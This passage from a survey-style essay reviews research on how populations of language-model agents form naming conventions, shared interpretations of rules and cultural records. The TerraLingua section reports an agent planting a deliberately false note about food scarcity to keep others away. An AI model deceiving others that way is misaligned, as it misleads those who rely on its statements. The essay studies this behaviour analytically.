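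This is a good argument against the claim that the agents were following a memorized script for the whole group, but less so against the weaker objection that the models learned from human writing that copying a partner is a sensible way to coordinate. Ashery and colleagues more or less accept this, calling it a natural inference from the prompt. The four agents showed that copying recent partners is enough to produce consensus.

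Training could also explain two other results that Ashery and colleagues cite in their reply. They argue that agents reciting a known solution would not give in to a committed minority, but agents that had learned from their training data to copy their partners would. They also cite the Llama 3.1 populations that switched from Q to M without outside pressure. No textbook predicts this switch, but the model could have acquired a fixed leaning towards M in training.

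Training data could therefore explain how each agent responds to its partners, but it less easily explains which letter a particular group settles on, since M is not a textbook answer. This makes coordination games less open to the objection than games with a famous result, such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) changed the payoffs of this game so that responders did better to reject any offer below 40 points out of 100. Only one of 12 models adopted that threshold.

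Later experiments also removed some cues that might let a model recognise the game. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), 24 GPT-4o agents played a naming game without rewards and still converged. The agents couldn't have recognised this version from its payoffs, though they might have recognised it from other cues.

Barrie and Törnberg note that economics students reach equilibrium in coordination games more often than other people do. A convention that forms among economics students is still a real convention. Their objection weakens the claim that language models develop conventions the way humans do much more than it weakens the claim that populations of models develop conventions at all.

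### What counts as evidence of a convention

The simplest test is to repeat the simulation many times from the same starting conditions. If the agents agree within each run but settle on different options in different runs, the choice must have depended on what happened during each run.

To show that a convention emerged from interaction, researchers need to see agents agree within each run but settle on different names across runs. Agents that never interacted would also produce different results from run to run, but they would hardly ever agree. If 24 agents each chose independently between two equally likely names, all of them would pick the same one about once in eight million tries. If every run ends on the same name, the agents may simply share a preference, such as one for the letter "A".

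Bin Tareaf found that the effect of such a preference is easily mistaken for negotiation. In his naming game, agents at first all saw the ten names in the same order, and conventions seemed to form with hardly any negotiation. When he gave each agent its own order, seven of eight models still coordinated but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer coordinated reliably. Ashery and colleagues shuffled their lists from the start, so this problem doesn't affect their results.

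It takes many runs to tell whether a population can settle on more than one name. If one name wins 90% of the time, the probability that five runs all end on it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so five identical results are weak evidence that no other name can win. With 40 runs, the probability falls to about 1.5%.

By this test, the least lopsided results in Ashery and colleagues' study are the best evidence of convention. Among Claude populations, 26 settled on M and 14 on Q, and among Llama 3 populations, 24 settled on F and 16 on J. The results in which all 40 populations settled on M are better evidence of collective bias than of convention.

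But a group can have a convention even if every run ends the same way. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 populations always settled on M when they started with empty memories. When Ashery and colleagues instead started them in agreement on Q, Llama 3 populations kept using it, although a single committed agent among 48 could overturn it. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q at once. Q was therefore a workable alternative to M for Llama 3 but not for Llama 3.1, whose agreement on M looks more like a shared preference than a convention.

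Researchers can also test whether the starting point matters when agents exchange opinions instead of names. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), agents told each other how likely they thought a claim was to be true. Populations running on two very small models ended at the same average belief whether they started at 0.3 or 0.7. For four other models, a difference of 0.1 at the start led to a difference of 0.017 to 0.049 at the end.

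This second kind of test matters most for large populations. Repeating the simulation produces the same word every time once a population exceeds the size at which Flint and colleagues' populations became predictable, even when a population that started with the other word would keep it. A researcher studying 100,000 agents therefore has to change the agents' history, for example by starting some populations with memories full of the less popular word and checking whether they return to the usual one.

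## How groups come to read words and rules alike

The ten agents with the store of credits can agree on a label such as "amber" and still disagree about what a rule covers. If five of them read "hoarding" as holding more than 20 credits and five as holding more than an agent can use, all ten will fine an agent that holds 60 credits and has no use for them. They won't notice the difference until Agent 3 saves 40 credits for a big job, which only the first five count as hoarding.

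*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous terms, which have several separate meanings, from vague ones, which have one meaning with an unclear boundary. "Hoarding" is both. Even if the agents agree that it means holding more than an agent can use, they still have to decide whether a job next month counts as a use. To establish that agents share an interpretation, researchers therefore have to give them new cases and compare their verdicts, not just check that they use the same word.

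### Describing the same shapes repeatedly

Psychologists use repeated description games to study how people come to share meanings. Two players see the same set of tangrams, which are abstract figures made of geometric pieces. One player, the director, describes a figure, and the other, the matcher, has to pick it out. The naming game doesn't require this matching step.

People's descriptions get much shorter as they repeat them. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *From Partners to Populations*, give the example of "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand", which may shrink to "martini" after three to six repetitions. People who missed the early rounds often can't follow the short version. When a new listener took over after six rounds in a 1992 experiment by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, the speakers went back to long descriptions and then shortened them again.

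People carry some of what they learn from one partner to the next. In a 2010 drawing game by Fay and colleagues, members of eight-person communities played with each other in turn. After a few changes of partner, their first drawings for a new partner began to resemble the ones they had settled on earlier, though the experiment had only four groups. Agreed descriptions can also extend to new objects, as *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) found when it tested 163 human pairs on shapes they hadn't discussed.

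### A lexicon for each partner

Hawkins and colleagues explain these findings with a hierarchical Bayesian model. An agent assumes that each partner k has its own lexicon, φₖ, which specifies what words mean to that partner. It also assumes that partners' lexicons come from a community-wide pattern, Θ, which it doesn't know either. After observing data Dₖ from partner k, it updates both beliefs at once:

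P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ)

The three factors on the right are how well the lexicon explains what the partner did, how common that lexicon would be in such a community, and how plausible such a community seemed beforehand.

Suppose Agent 11 joins the group with the store of credits. It thinks that either 90% of agents read "hoarding" as "more than 20 credits" or 90% read it as "more than an agent can use", and it considers the two equally likely. It then sees Agent 4 decline to fine Agent 3 for saving 40 credits, which reveals that Agent 4 uses the second reading. The probability that most agents use that reading rises to 0.9. The probability that the next stranger uses it is therefore

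0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If that stranger uses the same reading, the figure for the next one rises to 0.89. If the stranger uses the other reading, the figure falls back to 0.5, but Agent 11 still knows how to deal with Agent 4. Agent 11 would learn nothing more about strangers by watching Agent 4 do the same thing ten more times. In this model, a private reading can form between any two agents that keep meeting, while a community-wide one forms when agents deal with many partners.

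The model also explains why messages get shorter. A speaker prefers the message with the highest value of

(1 − w) × log(probability that the listener picks the right figure) − w × (cost of the message)

where w is how much the speaker cares about effort. Suppose w is 0.1, each word costs 1, and the eight-word martini description works 90% of the time. With natural logarithms, its value is about −0.9. At first, "martini" alone might work only 30% of the time, for a value of about −1.2, so the speaker uses the long version. Once the listener has learned what "martini" refers to and picks the right figure 90% of the time, the value of the short version rises to about −0.2. If w were 0, the speaker would have no reason to drop a single word.

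### Pairs of language-model agents

In early tests, language models did badly at this game. *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game* (Zhao and Conwell, 2025) compared human pairs with pairs of vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Over six rounds, the human pairs improved from 78% to 96% accuracy, while the model pairs stayed between 10% and 30%. Random guessing among the 12 figures would give about 8%. According to *TRACE* (2026), the five models tested included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

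The agents had the full conversation and feedback on their accuracy, and the directors' first descriptions appeared largely accurate. The matchers probably failed to connect the words with the pictures, which a pair must do before it can form a convention.

GPT-5 did much better. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs describe ten figures to each other over 50 rounds, divided into five blocks. The partners swapped roles every round and always learned which figure the director, the partner giving the description, had meant.

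| Pair | Accuracy in the first block | Accuracy at the end | Words per message at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two GPT-5 agents | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| One human, one agent | 54% | About 70% | About 30 |

The GPT-5 pairs became more accurate than the human pairs, but their messages started at 58 words and hardly got shorter. The model of Hawkins and colleagues predicts this for a speaker that gives no weight to effort. As Jones and colleagues report, *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) found that models did develop conventions with human listeners when their training rewarded success and penalized long messages.

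In a second experiment, researchers prompted GPT-5 to write short messages, shorten them over time, and compare the figures to familiar things. Messages between humans and agents became as short as those between humans, but accuracy remained lower, so length was not the main obstacle. In trial games, pairs of agents with the same prompt were brief and accurate. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need compatible ways of seeing the figures before they can build on each other's descriptions. In the first experiment, 68% of messages between humans were analogies, such as "the ice skater", compared with 5% of messages between agents, which mostly listed geometric parts.

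How well agent pairs do may depend on the task. Zeng and colleagues used pictures of baskets and kept the same partner as director throughout. Jones and colleagues note that the agent pairs in that study became less accurate from round to round.

### Groups of humans and agents

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined whose descriptions a group adopts when it includes many humans and AI agents. Each group had 24 members, all describing the same tangram. In each of 40 rounds, players met a random partner and each wrote one sentence about the figure. They then saw their partner's sentence and an embedding-based score of how similar the two were in meaning. The humans earned money according to this score. The humans knew that a partner could be an AI agent, but not how many agents there were. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

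| Share of agents | Agents and humans | Average similarity of final sentences | Who moved towards whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 and 24 | 0.70 | – |
| 12.5% | 3 and 21 | 0.75 | Agents moved more, but not significantly |
| 33.3% | 8 and 16 | 0.53 | Humans moved more |
| 50% | 12 and 12 | 0.59 | Humans moved more |
| 75% | 18 and 6 | 0.73 | Humans moved more |

Chen and colleagues see three regimes in these results. When agents are few, they adapt to the humans and help them agree. At intermediate shares of agents, neither side fully adapts to the other and agreement falls. When agents are a large majority, agreement returns, but it forms around the agents' way of describing things. The group with 12.5% agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 75% agents settled on "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". The humans in the 75% group also agreed less with their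 group's final description.

Chen and colleagues give two reasons why the agents' expressions prevail. Agents start with similar descriptions because they share the same training, whereas humans start with very different ones. Humans also adopt more of their partners' wording in the early rounds than agents do.

A simple calculation shows how much difference the second factor can make. Suppose all agents start with one description and all humans with another, and after each meeting a human moves twice as far towards its partner's description as an agent does. If agents make up a share p of the group, the humans end up covering this fraction of the distance between the two descriptions:

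2p / (2p + (1 − p))

That is 22% when p is 12.5%, 50% when p is a third, and 86% when p is 75%. A third of the group can therefore have as much influence as the other two thirds. But in this calculation everyone ends up agreeing at every value of p, so it doesn't explain why agreement dropped at intermediate values.

The researchers also changed the agents' prompts in groups where agents made up one third of the members. Telling agents to stick to their own wording increased their influence on the ideas in the final descriptions relative to their influence on the words, but agreement fell by 9.6%. Telling them to imitate their partners reduced this relative influence and didn't significantly change agreement. With a smaller model, whose descriptions varied more from round to round, similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73, close to the level humans reached without agents.

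The paper reports that agents contributed 60.7% of the final words when they made up a third of the group. This figure is corrected for group size, so 50% would mean that agents and humans contributed equally per head. A typical agent therefore contributed about one and a half times as much as a typical human, a smaller lead than an uncorrected 60.7% would imply.

The three regimes are uncertain. The numbers of human participants (24, 21, 16, 12 and 6) imply that each share of agents was tested in only one group. Players in a group influence each other, but the statistical tests treat them as independent, so the tests can't rule out that the 33.3% group went badly by chance. Naming games show how much groups can differ by chance. The finding that agents start closer together is more secure, because it compares sentences written before anyone had interacted.

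Players also never had to pick out a shape, so two of them could write the same sentence and score highly while seeing quite different things in the figure. The experiment shows how groups come to share a description, but not whether they agree on which other shapes it would describe.

### Five models read the same rules

To apply a rule, somebody has to decide whether a given act breaks it. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five models to judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules. The rules came from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models. The judges were two Qwen models, two Gemma models and Llama 3.3 70B, all open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters.

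He and colleagues measure disagreement by entropy. If a share p(y) of the judges gives verdict y, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

When all five judges agree, H is 0. When they split three to two, it is

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97

A four-to-one split gives 0.72, so a single dissenter already brings the entropy three quarters of the way to its maximum for five judges.

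For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, the share was more than 85%. One required recognition of a right to equality, and the other required the reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". It's hard to say whether a reply about a spreadsheet formula, for example, indicates such a desire, so some of the disagreement may be about whether a rule applies at all.

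The researchers then told the judges how to interpret the rules, using 12 strategies based on legal practice. Judges using the narrow strategy keep to the literal text, while those using the broad one consider a rule's purpose. The other ten strategies are more specific principles that courts use. Without instructions, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average, though this varied by rule.

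He et al. tested the strategies on the five rules with the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. For all five, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the judges had no strategy. Giving every judge the same strategy usually reduced disagreement. Many strategies did so for a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did for the rule about humanity's benefit.

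Rewriting the rules had a larger effect in a separate experiment, which used one Qwen model prompted with each of the 12 strategies in turn. Another model rewrote five rules to reduce disagreement between the 12 readings. For the rule to "minimize overall threats to humanity", entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033 after the rule was reworded to prioritize actions that reduce global risks. Entropy also fell substantially for the other four rules. But since all 12 readings came from the same model, this doesn't show that different models would agree on how to read the new wording.

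A rewrite can also produce agreement by making a rule easier to satisfy. One original rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the new version only prohibited promoting or condoning them. One passage of the paper swaps the two versions. A soup recipe arguably breaks the old rule but clearly satisfies the new one, as nearly any ordinary reply would. Most of the seven people who checked the selected rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning, but this change seems important. Similarly, the ten agents could all agree on a rule against holding more than 20 credits, but it would penalise Agent 3 for preparing for a job.

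The judges never saw each other's verdicts, so the study measures how much models disagree but can't show them forming an interpretive convention. To look for one, researchers could let groups of judges discuss their verdicts, then give them new cases and check whether different groups settle on different readings.

### Precedents and appointed interpreters

Courts have two ways of keeping interpretations consistent that groups of agents could borrow. One is to follow precedent, which means deciding new cases like similar old ones. Suppose the agents rule that Agent 3 wasn't hoarding, because it needed the credits for a job. When Agent 8 later saves 35 credits for a job, the others can look up that ruling instead of arguing again about what counts as hoarding. They still have to decide whether the cases are similar. If Agent 8's job is months away, some agents might say the precedent doesn't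 apply.

Case Law Grounding, a method by Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang that He and colleagues mention, uses past cases to guide decisions by humans and AI. In a simulation, the agents could write the rulings themselves. Researchers could then delete the rulings in some runs and check whether the agents' verdicts diverge.

The group could instead appoint an interpreter whose verdicts everyone follows. *Normative Modules* (2024) describes language-model agents designed to follow such an interpreter, which the paper calls a classification institution because it classifies conduct as acceptable or not. There may be several candidates, so an agent must work out from its observations and memories which one the group treats as authoritative. It then follows that institution's classifications when choosing its actions.

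An agent has a reason to follow the institution even when it disagrees with a ruling. Suppose Agent 6 thinks Agent 3 is hoarding, but the interpreter rules that it isn't. If the other agents follow the interpreter, Agent 6 would be the only one to impose a fine and would gain nothing by it. Under the paper's definition of an institution, no agent gains by sanctioning according to a different classification while everyone else follows the official one. The cars obeying their signals at the crossing were in the same kind of equilibrium.

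When a group appoints an interpreter, its agents only have to agree on whom to follow, rather than on what each rule means. That choice is a convention, much like "amber". If half the agents follow Agent 2's rulings and half follow Agent 5's, they are no better off than when each used its own reading.

### Agreement between strangers

Agents can also read words and rules alike without a precedent, an interpreter or any contact. Two agents that run on the same model have learned from the same text and the same feedback, so they tend to read a sentence in the same way. Suppose a model, asked on its own, says 95% of the time that Agent 3 is hoarding. Two separate copies would agree with probability

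0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

and all ten agents would agree about 60% of the time without exchanging a message. Their unanimity would therefore be weak evidence that they had influenced each other.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested for this kind of agreement in a game where 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents described coloured tangram pieces to each other. They then made artificial pairs by matching one agent's messages with those of an agent from another pair that had described the same piece at a similar point in its game. The two agents in an artificial pair had similar experience but had never played together. If real partners had developed their own expressions, they should have shared more wording than the artificial pairs did.

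The AI agents shared wording with strangers about as often as with their real partners. On average, 97.9% of an agent's messages contained wording it shared with its real partner, and 98.2% contained wording it shared with a stranger. Among humans, about one message in five contained wording shared with the real partner, and hardly any contained wording shared with a stranger.

This is good evidence that shared wording alone doesn't show that agents have learned from each other, but weaker evidence that they learned nothing. The agents' messages were about eight times as long as the humans', so nearly all of them were bound to contain some shared phrase, which left little room for a difference to show up. A finer measure of how much wording partners reused over time was slightly higher for real pairs in the middle rounds. The agents also described each piece fewer than twice on average, because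 a game ended whenever a director gave away the answer.

By contrast, Jones and colleagues' GPT-5 pairs seem to have learned something, since their accuracy rose from 56% to 99%. They may have had more to learn, because their figures all looked like people, while Wang and colleagues' pieces differed in colour and size. But Jones and colleagues didn't compare partners with strangers. They could do so by exchanging partners between pairs after the fourth block. If accuracy fell back towards 56%, each pair must have developed its own way of describing the figures. If it stayed near 99%, the agents probably learned to read descriptions that any copy of GPT-5 would write.

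Shared training can also make different models agree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn of a "monoculture" in which all models resolve ambiguous terms the same way. But this agreement has limits. In a study by He and colleagues, five models from three developers served as judges and often disagreed about the same rule.

The difference between a trained reading and a convention would appear when the ten agents change how they read a rule as a group. Suppose nine of them decide that saving for a job is no longer hoarding. If Agent 6 was following a convention, it has a reason to switch, because it read the rule the old way to match the others. If it was relying on its training, it may keep fining Agent 3.

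## Shared records, inheritance and group history

A newcomer such as Agent 11 can learn in several ways that Agent 7 doesn't repay its loans. A successful agent might pass on a strategy that includes never lending to Agent 7. Another agent might have left a note about Agent 7 beside the store. The group might also keep a public archive of every message since the first day.

In each case, the past influences Agent 11 only if a record exists, Agent 11 reads it, and the record changes what Agent 11 does. A researcher can count the notes and check the logs to see which ones entered an agent's prompt. To show that the record changed behaviour, the researcher also needs to compare newcomers that can see it with newcomers that can't.

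### Strategies passed to the next generation

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had agents inherit strategies in a donation game that ran for ten generations. Each generation had 12 agents, which started with 10 units each. In every round, half were donors. A donor could give any share of its units, and the recipient got twice that amount. The roles then swapped. Before deciding, a donor saw what the recipient gave when it was last a donor, what the recipient's partner in that exchange had given the round before, and so on, up to three acts back.

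After 12 rounds, the program keeps the six richest agents and replaces the others. It averages scores over two games because agents that receive in the last round end up richer. Each newcomer reads the survivors' strategies and scores and must modify this advice into its own one-sentence strategy.

The paper says that no agent meets the same partner twice, but that is impossible over 12 rounds when each agent has only 11 possible partners. The repeat meetings probably matter little, since the prompt doesn't include an agent's own past dealings.

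Small differences in generosity lead to huge differences in wealth in this game. If everyone always gave everything, the average would rise from 10 to 15 in the first round, when only half the units are in donors' hands, and then double in each of the other 11 rounds:

15 × 2¹¹ = 30,720

If everyone always gave half, the average would end at about 394 units, and if everyone always gave 60%, it would end at about 931. One model's agents may therefore finish with twice as many units as another's by giving only a slightly larger share.

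The researchers ran the game five times with each of three models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average wealth rose over the generations. With GPT-4o, it fell in all five runs, though by a tiny amount in absolute terms. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it rose in several runs and then crashed. The agents' strategies changed accordingly. One first-generation GPT-4o agent planned to open by donating 20%, while one in the tenth generation planned to open with 6%. The corresponding Claude agents planned to open with 40% and 62%. The later Claude agent also planned to donate more in the final 14% of rounds, but it could never act on this because agents don't know how many rounds remain.

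The outcome seemed to depend heavily on the first generation. The founders gave 50%, 53% and 54% on average in the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, and 44% and 47% in the two where it didn't. Vallinder and Hughes suspect there is a threshold of initial generosity below which a group inevitably ends in mutual refusal. But if the founders' generosity had no effect, the two least generous groups would still be the two failures one time in ten. With two failures in five runs, it is also hard to agree with the paper's statement that Claude produces cooperation reliably.

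It is also unclear whether selection caused the increase. In the best Claude run, newcomers often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read, while in the best GPT-4o run they often gave less. If Claude newcomers always gave four percentage points more than the advice suggests, replacing half the group would raise the average by two points, and nine replacements would raise it by 18, even if the program picked the survivors at random. Vallinder and Hughes call this a mutation bias and did not test for it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes a condition without selection for this reason. But its agents don't know the rules of their market, so its results don't settle what caused the increase in the donation game.

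The program puts the advice in every newcomer's prompt. No run withheld it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the advice from the model's own tendencies. The evidence that the short history of donations changed behaviour is better. When the researchers cut that history from three acts to one, cooperation grew less with Claude, and the modest growth with Gemini disappeared.

In another version, donors could also punish recipients by spending units to destroy twice as many of theirs. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude agents did better on average than without this option, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters, or about four of the 7,200 in five runs. The threat of punishment may have helped, but Claude's runs varied so much that the gain could also be due to chance.

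All three models date from 2024, and they differed so much from each other that these results are a poor guide to how newer models would behave.

### Beliefs that spread in conversation

A newcomer can also hear about the past from agents that were there. *Project Sid* (2024), a technical report by the company Altera on its Minecraft simulations, claims that agents followed and changed collective rules, and passed on culture and religion. It describes its results as preliminary.

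Agents running on the same model may arrive at the same belief separately, so to show that a belief spread, researchers have to trace it from one agent to the next, as Park and colleagues did with the news of Isabella's party.

In a smaller test in *Project Sid*, a chef with limited food gave more to the characters it thought valued the chef most. But it could form this opinion from its own conversations, without hearing anything second-hand. A larger simulation ran 50 agents for 12 game days. Their combined judgement of how likeable an agent was became more accurate as more of them contributed. *Project Sid* suggests that gossip could explain this, but averaging could too, because individual errors tend to cancel out.

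False beliefs can spread in the same way. In the report's example, Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. The part of Abby's program that handles conversation replies "Sure thing!", while the part that handles actions sends her exploring. Bob then tries to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have. Altera's fix was to have a single module make the high-level decisions and pass them to both speech and action. This makes agents more likely to do what they say, but it doesn't help Bob check what Abby tells him.

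### Notes that outlive their authors

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, tests written records in a world where every agent dies. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid, each with 50 units of energy. They lose one unit per time step and gain more by stepping on food, so an agent that never eats dies at step 50. Even a well-fed agent dies at step 100. An agent can spend 50 units to produce a child, which inherits the parent's personality traits with random changes. Agents see only their immediate surroundings, remember little beyond a short note to themselves, and can give energy to their neighbours or steal it.

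Agents can also create artifacts, which are texts that stay on a square, forever if the author wishes. Other agents can read an artifact by standing on its square or carrying it, and they can edit, move or destroy it. A run lasts up to 3,000 steps, or 30 full lifetimes, so the founders' knowledge survives only if agents pass it on.

The researchers compared eight conditions with five runs each, using a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters. The paper gives these averages for six of them:

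| Condition | Length of run (steps) | Artifacts per agent | Longest chain of reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, memory of one step | 1,671 | 5.3 | 175 |
| Agents can write artifacts but never see them again | 2,251 | 3.3 | 51 |
| Prompt gives only the world's rules | 1,590 | 2.3 | 152 |
| Memory of 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 | 200 |
| Plentiful food and memory of 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 | 102 |
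| Prompt urges agents to create and innovate | 108 | 9.6 | Not given |

The other two conditions removed the personality traits and charged ten units of energy per artifact.

The condition where no agent can see artifacts is the most useful comparison, because records exist there but can't be read. Agents in those runs stole energy far more often and showed the least division of labour, so reading artifacts probably did change how agents treated each other. But part of the difference may arise because agents that never see an artifact also can't pick one up, edit it or give it away, which leaves them with fewer things to do besides moving, eating and stealing.

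Populations that couldn't read artifacts survived longest, which the paper attributes to lighter demands on the agents' attention. Another possible reason is that an agent can perform only one action per step, and a step spent editing a manifesto still uses a unit of energy. Agents urged to be creative wrote a great deal, rarely looked for food and hardly reproduced, so their populations died out after little more than one lifetime.

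To analyse thousands of texts, the researchers used what they call an AI Anthropologist, a set of prompts for two Claude models that read the logs after a run and never affect it. It works in several stages:

1. It labels each agent's behaviour from a fixed list, with tags such as "altruism" or "deception", and quotes the log as evidence. A second pass checks the labels.
2. A separate algorithm groups agents into communities according to how much they dealt with each other, and the Anthropologist labels each community's behaviour.
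3. It scores each artifact's novelty from 0 to 5, averaging five attempts.
4. It judges which earlier artifacts inspired each new one. The chains of reuse in the table count only links to which it gave a confidence of at least 0.7.

The paper mentions a comparison with human assessments but reports no results. Its table provides a rough check, since the Anthropologist still found chains up to 51 links long on average where agents couldn't see any artifacts. Some of these may reflect ideas that agents shared in messages or kept in memory, and others may be mistakes. Chains of 175 links are much longer, so much of the reuse is probably real. Long memory produced even longer chains in less than half the time, which fits poorly with the paper's claim that long memory didn't improve cultural development.

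Agents reused practical texts in particular. They combined earlier notes into survival guides and turned early offers of cooperation into a protocol for sharing energy. One agent left path markers for itself, and others later used them to navigate and find food. Nearly all artifacts added nothing new. In the standard condition, fewer than one in 200 received a medium or high novelty score. Late in one run, an artifact contained an order for all agents to report to a command hub, and other agents responded with manifestos for independence.

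Some notes could mislead even when their authors were honest. Coordinates are relative to the agent, whose own square is always (0,0). "Food is at (6,6)" is therefore correct for anyone who reads it where the author wrote it, until an agent eats the food. If an agent carries the note elsewhere, the same coordinates refer to a different square. Some notes were deliberate lies. One agent left a warning that food was sparse in the south, and its private reasoning shows it wanted to keep others out of its way. The paper doesn't report whether any of them stayed away.

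Most records had few readers. On average, 41% of the agents in the author's community read a given artifact, compared with 6% of agents outside it. This gap arises partly because the algorithm that defined the communities gave one exchange of artifacts as much weight as ten messages. Norms didn't depend on artifacts. The Anthropologist found the most norms per community where artifacts were invisible, so agents must have passed norms on in messages, although the count doesn't show how long the norms lasted.

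### A public archive with few lasting effects

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote, and can all access its archive. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examines the network's first 12 days, up to 8 February 2026, using data on 290,251 posts by 38,830 agents and more than 1.8 million comments. It defines socialization as a change in an agent's observable behaviour that comes from sustained interaction with other agents, beyond any drift that would have happened anyway.

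The study looked for convergence across the whole network by turning each post into an embedding. The average embedding soon changed little from day to day, while individual posts remained very different from each other. The stable average is weak evidence of a shared culture, because an average over tens of thousands of posts would change little from day to day even if the agents never read each other's posts.

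The tests on individual agents are more informative. One asks whether agents learn from votes. It takes ten consecutive posts by an agent, picks out the three with the most votes and the three with the fewest, and checks whether the next ten posts are closer in meaning to the popular ones. The score is

(increase in distance from the unpopular posts) − (increase in distance from the popular posts)

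If the distance from the unpopular posts rises from 0.30 to 0.32 and the distance from the popular ones falls from 0.30 to 0.25, the score is 0.02 − (−0.05) = 0.07, which suggests that the agent is adapting to its audience. Li and colleagues found scores centred on zero, and the scores looked almost the same when they shuffled the votes at random.

Another test compares the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on a post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. If the post had influenced the agent, the later posts should be more similar to it. Similarity increased no more than it did for a random post from the same day. Commenting suggests that the agent had read the post, so agents here seem to read a record without acting on it.

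These tests cover only unusually active agents, because filling both windows takes at least 40 posts and the average author wrote between seven and eight. The study also found that the most active agents changed least over time. The researchers removed any post that appeared more than 1,000 times word for word, which is a sensible way to exclude spam but also excludes the most blatant copying. The tests measure what agents write about and how they phrase it, so they could miss other changes in behavior. An agent that learned from others not to share passwords, for example, might keep writing about the same subjects.

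No agent stayed influential for long either. The researchers ranked agents each day with PageRank, which gives an agent a higher score if high-scoring agents comment on its posts. The few agents at the top changed from day to day. The most commented-on agent received only 4,462 comments, about 0.2% of the total.

To test for shared memory, the researchers published 45 posts on Moltbook asking who the most influential users were or which posts were most notable. Only 15 received any comments, and only one of those drew references to accounts or posts that existed. This may reflect how few agents noticed the questions more than what they remembered, since 81% of all Moltbook posts received comments, compared with a third of the test posts.

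Li and colleagues conclude that an agent's model or initial prompt determines what the agent writes, and that the society has no shared memory. The society's archive is enormous, but old posts and vote counts can affect an agent only if the agent's program puts them in the prompt.

The study also describes one practice that appeared quickly. Thousands of posts contributed to schemes for creating new digital tokens. Li and colleagues attribute this activity to direct incentives, but they don't trace whether the agents copied each other or their owners told them to join.

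### A long-running field case

The AI Village has kept agents together for much longer. AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, launched it in April 2025. Agents from different developers each have their own computer, share a group chat and work towards a common goal, such as raising money for charity.

The AI Village is not a controlled experiment. Its organisers change the goals and models over time, and there is no comparison village without the shared history. The project therefore can't show whether a new agent that adopts the others' habits learned them from the chat. The organisers could find out more by adding two copies of the same model, giving only one access to the old messages, and comparing what they do.

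## What happens when different models share a world

Copies of one model start out with the same habits. If all ten agents with the store of credits run on a model that seldom steals, we learn little about how they would treat a thief. If Agent 7 switches to a model that does steal, the other nine can tolerate the theft, punish it, or start stealing too. Starting to steal would be an example of normative drift, in which an agent comes to follow rules more or less closely because the agents around it do.

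In the fishery experiments by Curvo and colleagues, a GPT-4o mini agent stopped overfishing in a group with four DeepSeek agents, a small case of drift toward better behavior. Two larger projects mixed agents on purpose: a contest between agents designed by different teams, and the 15-day study in Emergence World.

### Twenty-five designs for one model

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest held in late 2024 for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Twenty-five teams submitted final agents, which all had to use Gemma 2 9B, a small open language model. Each team wrote only the surrounding program, which controls what the agent remembers, what it calculates and what goes into the prompt. The contest therefore shows how agents deal with unfamiliar designs, but not with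 unfamiliar models.

The agents played in variations of five situations:

- Friends choose a pub, each with a favourite, and some pubs close unexpectedly.
- Fruit merchants haggle over prices.
- Two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance.
- Workers decide whether to strike. A large enough strike raises everyone's wages, but a worker who stays at work still gets paid.
- Contestants in a reality show play games such as the prisoner's dilemma and talk between rounds.

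As in Melting Pot, an agent played in some scenarios mostly with copies of itself and in others as a visitor among unfamiliar agents. Teams could practise on public scenarios for two months, but the organisers ranked the final agents on 14 scenarios the teams hadn't seen. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios, so some designs probably fitted those scenarios too closely.

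The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent.

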